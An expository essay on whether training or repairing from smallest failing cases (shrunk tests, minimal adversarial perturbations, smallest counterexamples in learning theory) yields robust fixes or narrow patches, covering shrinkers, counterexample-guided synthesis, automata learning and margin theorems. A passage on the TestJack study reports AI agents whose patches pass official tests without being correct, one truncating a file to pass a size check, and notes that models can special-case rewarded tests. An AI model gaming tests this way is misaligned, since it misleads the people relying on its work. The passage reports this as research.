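# Does training on the smallest failures teach the right lesson?

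## What a smallest failure is, and what it could teach

When a program or a trained model fails, engineers usually reduce the failure to a smaller case before they repair it. They delete lines from the test, move an altered image back towards the original, or drop states from a model of the system, and they keep each change only if the failure still occurs. A person, a learning algorithm or an automatic tool then uses the remaining case as the starting point for the repair. This case is easy to read and quick to run, but it is only one case, and a change that fixes it may leave the rest of the fault in place.

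Suppose a program takes a whole number and looks up its answer in a table with entries for 0 to 36. Its programmer forgot that users can enter larger numbers, so the program is wrong on every input from 37 upwards. A random test fails on 5,812. A shrinker, a tool that makes a failing input smaller while checking that it still fails, then reports 37. Someone reading the report may realise that the table is too short and replace it with a calculation, or they may add one entry for 37. With the added entry, the reported test passes, but the program is still wrong on every input from 38 upwards.

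Hypothesis, a Python testing library, behaves this way. The *Glossary* in its documentation gives the example of a test that fails on every number from 10 upwards. The library tries 921, 212 and eventually 10, which all make the test fail, but it shows the user only the 10.

### Terms

A *failure witness*, or counterexample, is a specific input, execution, or part of a system that shows the system violating a requirement. A witness is a *smallest witness* if no other witness is smaller by a stated measure of size. In the example, 37 is the smallest witness by numerical value.

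The smallest witness is often too hard to find. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the paper that automated the shrinking of tests, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) point out that finding the global minimum by testing alone means trying every subset of the input's pieces, and an input of *n* pieces has 2ⁿ subsets. Tools therefore stop at a *locally minimal* witness, from which no single piece can be removed without the failure disappearing. (Zeller and Hildebrandt call this "1-minimal" and use "local minimum" for a witness with no smaller failing subset.) A locally minimal witness can be larger than the smallest one. For example, suppose a program rejects any text with unbalanced brackets, then crashes if the remaining text contains the letter x. The input "(x)" is locally minimal because the program rejects it if just one bracket is removed and doesn't crash if the x is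 removed. But "x" alone also crashes the program, and a tool that removes one character at a time from "(x)" will never find it.

A *narrow patch* removes the failures the repairer saw but leaves others with the same cause, as the extra table entry for 37 does. A *robust fix* also removes failures with the same cause that the repairer never saw, as the calculation does. Both pass the test that exposed the fault, so passing it doesn't show which kind of repair was made.

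### Small by which measure

Most failures have no obvious order, as whole numbers do, so somebody has to choose one. In *Notes on Test-Case Reduction*, MacIver (2019) recommends fixing a total order in advance, so that one of any two distinct test cases is always better. Counting digits alone would not give a total order, because 37 would tie with 99. MacIver, who develops Hypothesis, mostly uses an order that prefers the shorter sequence and breaks ties alphabetically.

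The usual measure depends on the kind of system:

- For a test, size is commonly length, such as the number of lines or characters left after deletion.
- For a system that moves between states at random, it can be the number of states in a part that already makes a bad event too likely (a critical subsystem).
- For an image, it is the distance between the altered picture and the original.

Distance measures how close a failing input is to a correct case, whereas the other measures capture how much the input contains. A photograph with a faint change that makes a classifier fail is as big a file as the original, but it differs only slightly from a picture the classifier gets right. A result about one kind of smallness therefore need not hold for the other.

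How size is measured can also affect how well a repair goes, though perhaps not by much. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered a pool of counterexamples for each bug in code written by language models. They then gave the model the smallest, the median or the largest, judged by lines of code executed, running time or length in tokens, the units of text a model reads. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, the counterexample with the fewest tokens raised the share of correct programs by 13.2 percentage points, the median one by 10.2 and the longest by 9.1. The smallest by the other two measures raised it by 12.4 and 11.4 points. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the gap between shortest and longest was under half a point. The comparison is useful because the bug stays the same while the counterexample changes size, but "smallest" here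 means smallest in the pool, and the researchers did not tell the model that no smaller failure existed.

### Four uses of a witness

A witness can be used as data for updating a model's weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network does. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) takes a correctly classified image, searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err (in practice, an approximation to it), and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that are altered to make it fail and labelled with the correct answer. The smallest witness changes as the weights change, so the procedure has to search for it repeatedly.

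In program synthesis, a witness is a constraint. A learner proposes a program and a verifier checks it. If the program is wrong, the verifier returns an input on which it fails, and the learner's next program must be right on that input and all the earlier ones. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, ask whether it matters if the verifier returns minimal counterexamples instead of arbitrary ones. In the running example, a learner that can only add table entries would receive 37, then 38, then 39, and would satisfy every constraint so far without ever producing a correct program. A learner whose candidates include the calculation may need only one or two rounds. Both learners get the same witnesses but choose from different sets of programs.

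Language models have made a third use common, in which the witness is text in a repair prompt. The model is given the task, the faulty code and a failing input, and writes a new version of the code. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested how much a concrete case helps, using 65 questions about the safe operation of a medical machine. A solver checked the language model's answers and rejected the unsafe ones. With no feedback, 55.4% of the final answers were correct, and telling the model only that its answer was rejected raised this to 58.5%. Naming the violated requirements raised it to 80.0%, and adding a concrete counterexample to those requirements raised it to 98.5% (64 of 65). This is a strong result for showing a case, but the score only measures whether the model corrected its answer to the given question, which a narrow patch would also achieve.

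Finally, a witness can be a regression test, kept to catch an old fault if it returns. Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* explains that the library saves failing inputs and retries them on the next run before generating new ones, and that a programmer can also write an input permanently into the source code. After the narrow patch, a stored 37 would pass, but the new inputs tried after it would probably fail, and the shrinker would then report 38.

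Only updating the weights is training in the strict sense, because only then does the witness cause a lasting change in a model that will process other inputs. A synthesizer learns from its counterexamples, but it learns one program and has no weights to adjust. A witness in a prompt affects only that one answer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A regression test only accepts or rejects what somebody else has produced. But if developers reward a model during training for passing a set of tests, those tests become training data, and a model that special-cases them earns the reward.

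### Why a small case should help

The argument for shrinking a failing test is that it removes distractions. MacIver writes of a shrunken test that "every feature of it is in some way essential", which helps a developer find the fault. This holds even for a test that is only locally minimal.

Zeller and Hildebrandt also argue that a simplified bug report is more general, because it covers other reports that differ from it only in irrelevant details. In July 1999 the database of the Mozilla web browser held more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and the project was recruiting volunteers to simplify them by hand. In one of the paper's cases, printing an 896-line web page crashed the browser. Zeller and Hildebrandt's program took 57 tests to cut the page down to a single tag, `<SELECT>`, which creates a menu. This suggested that printing any page with such a menu might cause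 the crash, which nobody could have told from the original 896 lines.

Patrick Winston had a similar idea about machine learning even earlier. His 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built of toy blocks. The negative examples had to be *near misses*, scenes that are not arches but differ from the program's current model of an arch in only one respect. If a scene differed in five ways, the program could not determine which of the five disqualified it.

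Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, walk through a lesson of four scenes:

1. The program sees an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and stores a description of the parts and their relations.
2. It sees the same blocks with the uprights touching, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The one difference is the contact, so the program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch.
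3. It sees a structure in which the uprights do not support the top block, again not an arch. Support becomes compulsory.
4. It sees an arch with a wedge on top in place of a brick. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both shapes, finds "prism", and now accepts any prism as the top.

This is about as favourable a setting as a small failure could have. The witness is close to a correct case, and the learner has both that case for comparison and the information that the single difference matters. The number 37 alone provides none of this. The pair of 36, which works, and 37, which does not, would be closer to what Winston's program received. Even Winston's program needed two different near misses to learn two different conditions, and neither near miss could have replaced the other, however small it was.

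Some direct evidence suggests that a smaller failing input can lead a model to a robust fix instead of a narrow patch. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest program that compares two sorted lists from the back and stops when either list runs out, leaving the remaining items in the longer list unchecked. The failing input was a file of more than 3 megabytes. Given the whole file, a language model added a superficial guard and the program kept failing. Given a three-line version, the same model added a second loop to scan the remaining items, and the program passed every official test. This is one example, chosen to motivate the paper's method, but it does show that a large failing input doesn't prevent a narrow patch. Yang, Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to models losing track of details in the middle of long prompts.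 If that is right, the benefit comes from brevity and would be smaller for a model that reads long inputs well.

### Why it may mislead

A single small failure is consistent with many rules. Someone who knows only that the program fails on 37 cannot tell whether it fails on 37 alone, on all odd numbers, or on every number from 30 upwards. A guarantee that nothing smaller fails would rule out some of these possibilities, and a varied set of other failing inputs, such as 212 and 921, would rule out different ones.

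| Where the program might be wrong | Shown 37 | Shown 37, and told that nothing smaller fails | Shown 37, 212 and 921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on 37 | possible | possible | excluded |
| On every odd number | possible | excluded | excluded |
| From 30 upwards | possible | excluded | possible |
| From 37 upwards | possible | possible | possible |

The guarantee that 37 is the smallest failure establishes where the fault begins, but it doesn't rule out the narrow reading. Varied failures rule out that reading but leave the starting point uncertain. Together they leave only the true rule of these four, though more contrived rules would still fit, such as a fault at 37 and then at every number from 200 up. Knowing only that 37 is a small number rules out none of them. An experiment that gives a learner "minimal counterexamples" may change their size, their variety and what the learner knows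 about them all at once, in which case its result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Shrinking can also hide how bad a fault is. In *The Threshold Problem*, a 2017 Hypothesis post, MacIver recalls a user whose test required a numerical error to stay below a limit, say 0.5. Hypothesis reported a case with an error of 0.500001. The user took this for a harmless rounding problem, but the error could grow arbitrarily large. The shrinker had worked as intended and found nearly the mildest failure available. Anyone who trusted that example might have raised the limit to 0.51 and left the fault unfixed.

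The smallest difference between success and failure is no safer as a guide to the cause. Zeller and Hildebrandt looked for the least change separating a Mozilla input that crashed from one that did not, and found a single character, the "<" that opens the `<SELECT>` tag. The same character opens every other tag in HTML, so a repair aimed at it would be absurd. A programmer knows this and investigates the menu that the tag creates. A learner needs some equivalent knowledge. Minsky and Papert make this point about the arch program, where what it learns depends on the examples chosen, their order, and the concepts it already has. Examples in the wrong order could put it "irreparably off the track". If its vocabulary had lacked "prism", it would have learned something else from the wedge.

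Telling the learner which rule it broke may avoid part of the problem. He et al. gave models the same failure in two forms, either as an input with its expected and actual output, or as a violation of a general property, for example that a sorted list must never decrease. The models initially solved 28.1% of hard contest problems. This rose to 32.0% when they were given the input and outputs, and to 36.2% when they were given the violated property. About half of the larger gain therefore depended on information that the failing case did not contain.

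### How to tell a robust fix from a narrow patch

A repair should be judged on inputs that failed for the same reason before the repair but were not shown to the learner or repairer. The score is the percentage of these inputs that the system now gets right. The extra table entry for 37 scores zero, and the calculation scores 100%. The test should also check that inputs that worked before still work, since a repair can remove one fault by creating another.

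In practice nobody has the full list of such inputs, and deciding what counts as "the same cause" takes judgement. Experimenters who plant a fault themselves know its extent. With real software, they usually hold back some tests and hope that these cover the fault.

That hope is often misplaced. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 4,487 code changes that AI agents had written for tasks in five benchmarks and that had passed all the official tests. For each change, its system tried to write a "witness test", which checks something the task asked for, passes on the reference solution and fails on the agent's. It succeeded for 1,545 (34.4%). In one case, the official test required a compressed file to be shorter than another, and the agent's code cut the end off the file until it was, leaving something that no program could decompress. Not all 1,545 are narrow patches in the sense used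 here, because many agents overlooked a requirement that no test had shown them. The figure is better read as a warning about *plausible patches*, changes that pass every available test whether or not they are correct.

Some researchers read the code instead of running more inputs. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gave models a programming problem with a few test cases and had a second model judge whether the answer worked in general or merely listed the tested inputs in a chain of if-statements. Reading can catch a special case for 37 that the held-back inputs miss, but it is less reliable on patches that only look general. A neural network's rule is spread over its weights, so there is no chain of if-statements to read, and researchers have to rely mostly on unseen failures to test it.

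## Proofs about learners that must be exactly right

A narrow patch can look successful when nobody checks it beyond the available tests. Learning theorists have studied a setting where this can't happen, because the learner finishes only when its rule is right on every input. In that setting, they can prove how many counterexamples a learner needs, and whether it needs fewer when each one is the smallest available.

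### Equivalence queries

The learner proposes a rule to a teacher who knows the true rule. The teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the two rules disagree. After a counterexample, the learner proposes another rule. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, calls each proposal an *equivalence query* and lets the teacher choose any counterexample, including the least helpful one.

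Suppose a program takes inputs from 0 to 1000 and fails on every input from some threshold *t* upwards, where *t* can be any of those inputs. The learner first guesses that nothing fails, so every failing input is a counterexample. The true threshold is 37, as in the table program described earlier. If the teacher returns 900, the learner can conclude only that *t* is at most 900, which leaves 901 possible values. If the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, and the learner knows this, the learner receives 37 and can conclude that *t* is 37.

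The result changes if failures can form any unbroken interval, such as 37 to 212, because the smallest failure then fixes only the lower end:

| What the learner knows | Thresholds left | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,001 | 501,501 |
| 900 fails | 901 | 91,001 |
| 37 fails | 38 | 36,632 |
| 37 fails and nothing smaller does | 1 | 964 |

A failure at 37 leaves far fewer possible thresholds than one at 900, so the low number helps by itself. But it still leaves 38, and only the guarantee that nothing smaller fails reduces them to one.

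The learner's next guess matters too. Suppose the failures run from 37 to 212, the teacher always returns the smallest counterexample, and the learner has seen 37. If it guesses that everything from 37 to 1000 fails, it receives 213, the first input that works again, and now knows the interval. If it guesses that only 37 fails, it receives 38, then 39, and so on up to 212, and needs 175 more counterexamples.

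A learner can still find a threshold efficiently when the counterexamples are unhelpful. If it always proposes the middle value of those still possible, any counterexample eliminates at least half of them, so nine counterexamples are enough to narrow 1,001 values to one. Getting the smallest counterexample saves eight rounds, which is useful, but the task is feasible without it. For richer rules, feasibility can depend on getting the smallest counterexample.

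### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter moves it from one state to another, and it accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The learner has to find an automaton that accepts exactly the right strings.

Angluin proved that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time using equivalence queries alone. Polynomial time here means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, measured by the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample so far. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions. It applies only to learners that state each proposal as an automaton, and it doesn't rule out learning a rule that is only approximately right.

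She starts with a task like guessing a password. Exactly one string of *n* bits is correct, and the learner must name a single string in each query. The teacher can keep answering that the named string is wrong, which eliminates only that string. In the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, or 1,023 for ten bits. If the learner may also propose "no string is correct", one query reveals the password, because the password is the only possible counterexample.

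For automata, Angluin built a large family of targets with the same weakness. Each target is a simple test on strings of 2*n*² bits, divided into *n* blocks. In each block, the target compares one bit in the first half with the bit at the same position in the second half, and it accepts the string if the two bits match in every block. The targets differ in which positions they compare, and with *n* choices per block there are *n*ⁿ of them. A string passes all the tests if the two halves of every block are identical, but an automaton that accepts only such strings needs exponentially many states.

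Once *n* is large enough, an automaton of polynomial size must therefore make one of two mistakes. If it rejects a completely matching string, the teacher can return that string, which eliminates no targets because they all accept it. Otherwise, it accepts some string whose halves differ in more than a quarter of the positions in every block. The teacher can return that string, which eliminates at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the targets, or less than one in a trillion for *n* = 100. Some proposal would split the targets more evenly, but it is too large for the learner to write down.

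Smallest counterexamples remove this obstacle if the order also breaks ties between strings of equal length. Ibarra and Jiang (1988), in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can find an automaton in polynomial time if the teacher always returns the first counterexample, with strings ordered by length and then alphabetically. They also showed that minimal length alone does not reduce the difficulty. All the strings that matter in Angluin's family have the same length, so a teacher who must return a shortest one can still choose the least informative. But minimal length is enough for some other kinds of rule. Ibarra and Jiang proved this for pattern languages, where a rule is a template such as "a, then any text, then the same text again".

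Their method needed |Σ|*n*³ smallest counterexamples, where |Σ| is the number of letters in the alphabet and *n* is now the number of states. Birkendorf, Böker and Simon (1998), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples*, reduced this to fewer than |Σ|*n*². For two letters and ten states, that is a drop from 2,000 to fewer than 200. Similar results hold for automata that compute a number for each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. Bergadano and Varricchio (1995), in *Learning behaviors of automata from shortest counterexamples*, gave a polynomial-time method for these, and Forster (1999), in *Learning Multiplicity Automata from Smallest Counterexamples*, reduced the number of counterexamples to *n*(*n* + 1)|Σ| + 2, which is 222 for the same sizes. Forster also proved that every method needs at least *n*²|Σ|/64, so the number must grow at least as fast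 as *n*² even with the smallest counterexamples.

A smallest counterexample shows the learner that its proposal is right on every shorter string. If the first counterexample has six letters and the alphabet has two, the learner now knows the correct answer for all 63 strings of up to five letters, counting the empty string. Angluin had shown in 1987 that automata are learnable in polynomial time if the learner may also ask about individual strings of its choice (a *membership query*). A smallest counterexample gives the learner the answers to many such queries at once.

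### Smallest against random

These results compare the smallest counterexample with the worst one, which a teacher picks to hold the learner back. Real testing tools rarely choose counterexamples this way. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study "symmetric" teachers, who would return the same counterexample, or choose with the same probabilities, if the learner's rule and the true rule were swapped. A teacher who returns the smallest counterexample in a fixed order is symmetric, and so is one who draws a counterexample at random.

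Braverman and colleagues prove that, for every finite set of candidate rules and every symmetric teacher, some learning method needs on average only a number of queries proportional to the *Littlestone dimension*. This dimension is defined using trees of yes-or-no questions, each about the correct answer on one input. It is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every possible series of answers fits some candidate rule. The dimension is nine for the 1,001 thresholds and one for the password task. A few queries are therefore enough on average for the password task, where a hostile teacher could force the learner to make 2ⁿ − 1.

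The dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. There are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰ ways to choose the transitions and accepting states of a ten-state automaton on two letters, so the dimension is at most 76. A learner with unlimited computing time could therefore learn the automaton from some fixed multiple of 76 counterexamples, whether they are the smallest or random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner can compute its proposals quickly, as the automata methods can.

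This weakens the case that smallness itself helps. Much of the improvement over Angluin's result comes from removing the hostile teacher, which random counterexamples also do. The smallest counterexamples can still be better for particular tasks, such as learning the thresholds.

The learner also has to suit the teacher. Suppose exactly one input between 0 and 1000 fails, and it is 900. A learner that proposes "only 0 fails", then "only 1 fails", and so on gets its own guess back as the smallest counterexample each time, so it needs 900 counterexamples to reach the right answer. A learner that starts with "only 1000 fails" gets 900 as its first counterexample.

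### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided synthesis follows the same pattern, with a software verifier as the teacher. The learner often fills gaps in a partial program, which restricts what it can propose. General-purpose logic solvers commonly serve as both learner and verifier. An engineer can therefore choose or redesign the verifier, so it makes sense to ask which counterexamples it should return.

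Jha and Seshia introduce the question with a small example. Each candidate program accepts the whole-number points inside some rectangle, and the correct rectangle has corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The learner starts with a program that accepts everything, and the verifier returns the wrongly accepted point nearest the centre. The counterexamples could be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), one for each side, and the learner would need all four. An arbitrary counterexample such as (0, 900) barely narrows down where the top side lies, so it isn't obvious that a learner given arbitrary counterexamples will ever succeed.

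*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) numbers the possible behaviours of a program 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treats a program as the set of behaviours it allows. The learner receives a stream of correct behaviours that eventually includes all of them. After each proposal, the verifier may also return a behaviour that the proposal allows and the specification forbids. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right program after finitely many steps and never changes it again, even if it can't tell that it has finished. Success is not certain, because the set of candidates may be infinite.

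Jha and Seshia prove that smallest counterexamples make no further class of programs learnable. One direction is immediate, because a learner that copes with any counterexample copes with the smallest. For the other direction, they show how a learner can find the smallest counterexample for itself:

1. The learner proposes a program, and the verifier returns some counterexample *c*. The smallest counterexample cannot be larger than *c*.
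2. The learner goes through the numbers from 0 to *c* in order, skipping those its proposal does not allow.
3. For each remaining number *j*, it asks the verifier about a program that allows *j* and nothing else. The verifier returns a counterexample exactly when *j* is forbidden.
4. The first *j* that the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample, and the learner continues as if it had received *j* in the first place.

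In the threshold example, a learner that receives 900 would check 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find 37 on the thirty-eighth check. Jha and Seshia add that binary search would be faster. Ten checks are enough if the learner asks about its whole proposal cut off at some number. The procedure needs little memory, so the theorem holds for learners with limited memory as well as those that can store everything.

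The argument depends on two conditions. First, the learner must do the skipping in step 2, which the formula printed in the paper leaves out. Without it, the learner could pick a forbidden number that its proposal never allowed, which is not a counterexample to that proposal. Second, the verifier must answer questions about one-behaviour programs, even those outside the set of candidates. Most logic solvers can do this, but a human tester who only reviews finished programs might not.

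### Counterexamples bounded by correct cases

Jha and Seshia also analyse a verifier that returns a counterexample only if it is smaller than some correct case the learner has already seen. This restriction imitates common practice, since engineers often simulate a system only for as long as its known good runs last, or look for bugs by slightly altering a correct run.

For a learner with unlimited memory, this verifier is weaker than one that returns arbitrary counterexamples. Suppose the correct behaviours are either all the numbers, or the numbers from 0 up to some limit. If there is a limit, every forbidden number lies above every correct one, so the bounded verifier never returns anything. The learner sees only correct cases, and it can never be sure whether a larger one is still to come. With arbitrary counterexamples it proposes "all numbers", and any reply shows that there is a limit.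 (Jha and Seshia's own example omits the possibility of "all numbers". A learner could then succeed without counterexamples, by always guessing that the limit is the largest number seen. The corrected example also needs a stream of correct cases that can pause, so that a gap doesn't reveal that the stream has ended.)

With limited memory, neither the bounded verifier nor one that returns arbitrary counterexamples is better overall. In one of Jha and Seshia's examples, a late correct case reveals that the correct set is finite, but by then the learner has forgotten most of the members it saw. It can query the bounded verifier about numbers that are certainly forbidden, such as 9, 27 and 81. The verifier returns each of these only if a larger correct case has already appeared, so the learner needs to search for the forgotten members only up to the first number that isn't returned. Arbitrary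 counterexamples don't reveal this limit. As with smallest counterexamples, the learner benefits from knowing how the verifier chooses them.

### The fewest examples that could suffice

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the *teaching dimension* of a set of rules as the fewest labelled examples a teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out one rule from the set. It is two for thresholds, because if the limit is 36, the learner must see that 36 works and that 37 fails. Intervals need four examples, a working and a failing input at each end.

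The number of examples needed can be much larger. Suppose there are a thousand inputs and at most one of them fails. To prove by examples alone that none fails, the teacher has to show all thousand working.

Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesizer can never need fewer examples than the teaching dimension. If it did, they argue, those examples would form a shorter lesson than the shortest possible one. This bound is correct for a learner that uses the labelled examples and nothing else. But a smallest counterexample also comes with a guarantee that nothing smaller fails. That guarantee replaces a second example, so one smallest counterexample identifies a threshold even though the teaching dimension is two. Likewise, a learner that proposes "nothing fails" and hears "yes" has learned from one answer what would otherwise take a thousand examples.

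Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021), in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, show that the number of counterexamples a learner needs depends on how it chooses among rules that fit the evidence. They consider threshold rules, including thresholds along one of several axes, and a teacher who picks the most useful counterexample each time. A learner that chooses freely among the consistent rules needs two counterexamples, while a learner with a suitable fixed order of preference needs only one. For the simple thresholds above, a suitable preference is the highest threshold that fits, so after seeing 37 fail, the learner guesses 37. It doesn't need to be told that nothing smaller fails, because its preference already assumes so. If the teacher returned 900 instead, the same learner would guess 900 and be wrong.

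Jha and Seshia prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of counterexamples is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Each input rules out some of the wrong candidates, and the set as a whole must rule out all of them. An input is worth including if it eliminates candidates that the others don't, and a small input is not inherently better at that.

### Why the results do not conflict

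Smallest counterexamples make automata learnable in polynomial time, yet they add nothing to what a synthesizer can learn. Both can be true because the automata results count counterexamples and computing steps, while Jha and Seshia ask only whether the learner eventually succeeds and leave speed to later work. A learner given arbitrary counterexamples can find any automaton by trying all automata in order of size, but it may need an exponential number of attempts.

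The simulation also doesn't contradict Angluin's theorem. Asking Jha and Seshia's verifier about a program that allows only *j* amounts to a membership query about *j*, and automata are learnable in polynomial time with such queries. Angluin's teacher could answer the same proposal with some other string, without giving any information about *j*. The number of checks the simulation needs also depends heavily on how the learner searches. A two-letter alphabet has about two million strings of up to 20 letters, so checking them one at a time is slow, but binary search needs only 21 checks.

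In both theories, a smallest counterexample shows that the learner's proposal is wrong on that input and right on every earlier one. A learner that stores it only as a labelled example loses the second fact, which is what distinguishes a smallest counterexample from any other. Practical shrinking tools usually don't establish that fact, because they stop at a locally minimal counterexample and leave many other small inputs untried.

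Language models depart from these theories in a more basic way, because their answers don't reliably fit the examples they have. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked models to infer regular expressions, which are text patterns that describe the same sets of strings as finite automata. Their teacher sampled varied counterexamples from different parts of the disagreement between the model's expression and the correct one, rather than looking for the smallest. It could also merge similar cases into one, so that "S[0-9]#run" stood for S2#run, S8#run and the rest. Compared with ordinary prompting without counterexamples, success on the hardest tasks in two collections rose from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%.

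That is good evidence that counterexamples help such a learner, but we can't tell from it how much the variety contributed, because the full system also made the model reflect on its errors and retry. The retries were necessary because the models sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted counterexamples already in the prompt. The models also tended to fit the examples with overly specific or needlessly complicated patterns, so Liu and colleagues instructed them to prefer simpler ones and limited the patterns' length.

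## Proofs about learners fitted to data

An image or text classifier is trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. Training adjusts its weights a little at a time to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Unlike the learners in the theories above, the classifier doesn't have to be right on every input, so theorems about such learners are weaker. Some describe how far each training example is from failing, and others which features of the input the learner comes to rely on.

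### The margin

The *margin* of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. Ding and colleagues call the change from the input to that point the "shortest successful perturbation". This change is the smallest witness when size is measured by distance.

Consider a classifier that receives two numbers, computes the score 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 5, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its weights are *w* = (3, 4) and its offset is *b* = −5. The input (3, 4), for which "yes" is correct, scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to *w*, by 5 for each unit of distance, because *w* has length 5. The nearest failure is therefore 20/5 = 4 units away. The perturbation is (−2.4, −3.2), which leads to the point (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero. (Ding and colleagues count a tie as an error.)

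The theorems assume that the learner has the exact nearest point on the boundary between right and wrong answers. But a neural network's boundary is curved, and finding its nearest point is intractable in general.

### Lowering the loss at the nearest failure

Ding and colleagues define the loss as the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the correct one, so it is negative when the classifier is right. In the example it is simply minus the score, which is −20 at (3, 4) and 0 at (0.6, 0.8). Their theorem is that a suitably small training step that lowers the loss at the nearest failure increases the margin. The reasoning goes as follows:

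1. Before the step, the loss is negative at every point less than 4 units away. At a distance of exactly 4, it reaches zero at only one point.
2. The step makes the loss negative at that point and in a small region around it.
3. Elsewhere within 4 units, the loss was already below zero by at least some fixed amount, so a small enough step leaves it negative.
4. No point within 4 units now fails, so the nearest failure is further away.

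Raising *b* from −5 to −4, for example, lowers the loss at (0.6, 0.8) from 0 to −1. The input (3, 4) now scores 21, and its margin is 21/5 = 4.2.

The effect of the step depends on the input where it lowers the loss. Doubling both *w* and *b* lowers the loss at the original input from −20 to −40, but changes none of the classifier's answers and leaves the margin at 4. The loss at the nearest failure stays at zero after doubling, so training there gains nothing from this change.

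The theorem also requires the nearest failure to be unique. For example, if a classifier takes one number and outputs "yes" between −4 and 4, the training input 0 has a failure 4 units away on each side. Shifting the interval up by one fixes the failure at 4 but moves the other from −4 to −3, so the margin falls to 3.

For smooth functions, Proposition 2.1 of the paper gives the exact rate at which the margin *d* changes with a weight *θ*. With ordinary straight-line distance, the correct formula is

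∂*d*/∂*θ* = −(∂*L*/∂*θ*) / ‖∂*L*/∂*δ*‖,

where *L* is the loss at the nearest failure and *δ* is the perturbation. If a change in the weights lowers the loss there by 1, the boundary has to move outwards until the loss has climbed back by 1. In the example the loss climbs by 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary moves 0.2 units, which matches the rise from 4 to 4.2.

The printed formula lacks the minus sign. It gives −0.2 for the example, which would mean that raising *b* shrinks the margin. The last line of the proof drops the sign of a multiplier when solving for it. This doesn't affect the method, because the text gives the correct instruction, which is to move the weights so that the loss falls. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the rate separately and get the right sign. Their version also covers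 distance measured as the largest change to any single pixel, a common measure in work on images.

Many networks contain units whose output has a kink at zero, so the networks are not smooth. For these, Ding and colleagues prove only that some change to the weights lowers the loss at the nearest failure and increases the margin, provided the weights are not at a local minimum of that loss.

### Training at a fixed size

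The most common form of adversarial training fixes a distance in advance and trains on the point within that distance where the loss is highest, rather than on the nearest failure. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple formula for this highest loss when the classifier is linear. In the running example, the highest loss is −20 plus 5 times the distance.

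Suppose an update lowers this worst loss from its current value, *ρ*. By Theorem 3.1 of Ding and colleagues, the distance to the nearest point with a loss of *ρ* or more is then at least as large as before. If the training size equals the margin, *ρ* is zero and that distance is the margin. If the training size is smaller than the margin, *ρ* is negative or zero and the distance is only a lower bound on the margin. The distance is only an upper bound if the training size is larger.

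Three changes to the example classifier, each of which lowers the worst loss at its training size, have different effects on the margin:

| Training size | Change to the classifier | Worst loss within that size | Bound on the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *b* raised to −4 | 0 → −1 | exact | 4 → 4.2 |
| 2 | *w* doubled, *b* lowered to −18 | −10 → −12 | lower, 2 → 2.2 | 4 → 3.2 |
| 6 | *w* halved, *b* unchanged | 10 → 7.5 | upper, 6 → 7 | 4 → 3 |

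The margin can shrink even when the training size is below it, because raising a lower bound on the margin doesn't necessarily raise the margin itself. But it can't shrink below the training size, since every point within that distance still has a negative loss. A training size above the margin gives no such guarantee. For example, cutting *w* to a tenth, with *b* unchanged, lowers the worst loss at size 6 from 10 to 5.5 but makes the classifier get the original input (3, 4) wrong.

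This argument gives limited support for training on the smallest witness. The size of the perturbation matters relative to the current margin, and only the nearest failure always matches that margin. A fixed size that is small for one image may be too large for another, or for the same image earlier in training. Ding and colleagues infer that fixed-size training should start with small perturbations and gradually increase them, and they then tested this on images.

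### Many inputs at once

Both theorems concern a single input, but a training step changes weights that all inputs share. Xu and colleagues measured the resulting conflict. They ran one step of fixed-size adversarial training on a batch of images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then calculated whether the boundary was moving toward or away from each correctly classified image. Among images with margins below that fixed size, about 29% were losing margin, even though the step was computed from these same images. The share was almost the same for a network with ordinary training and for one that had already had some adversarial training.

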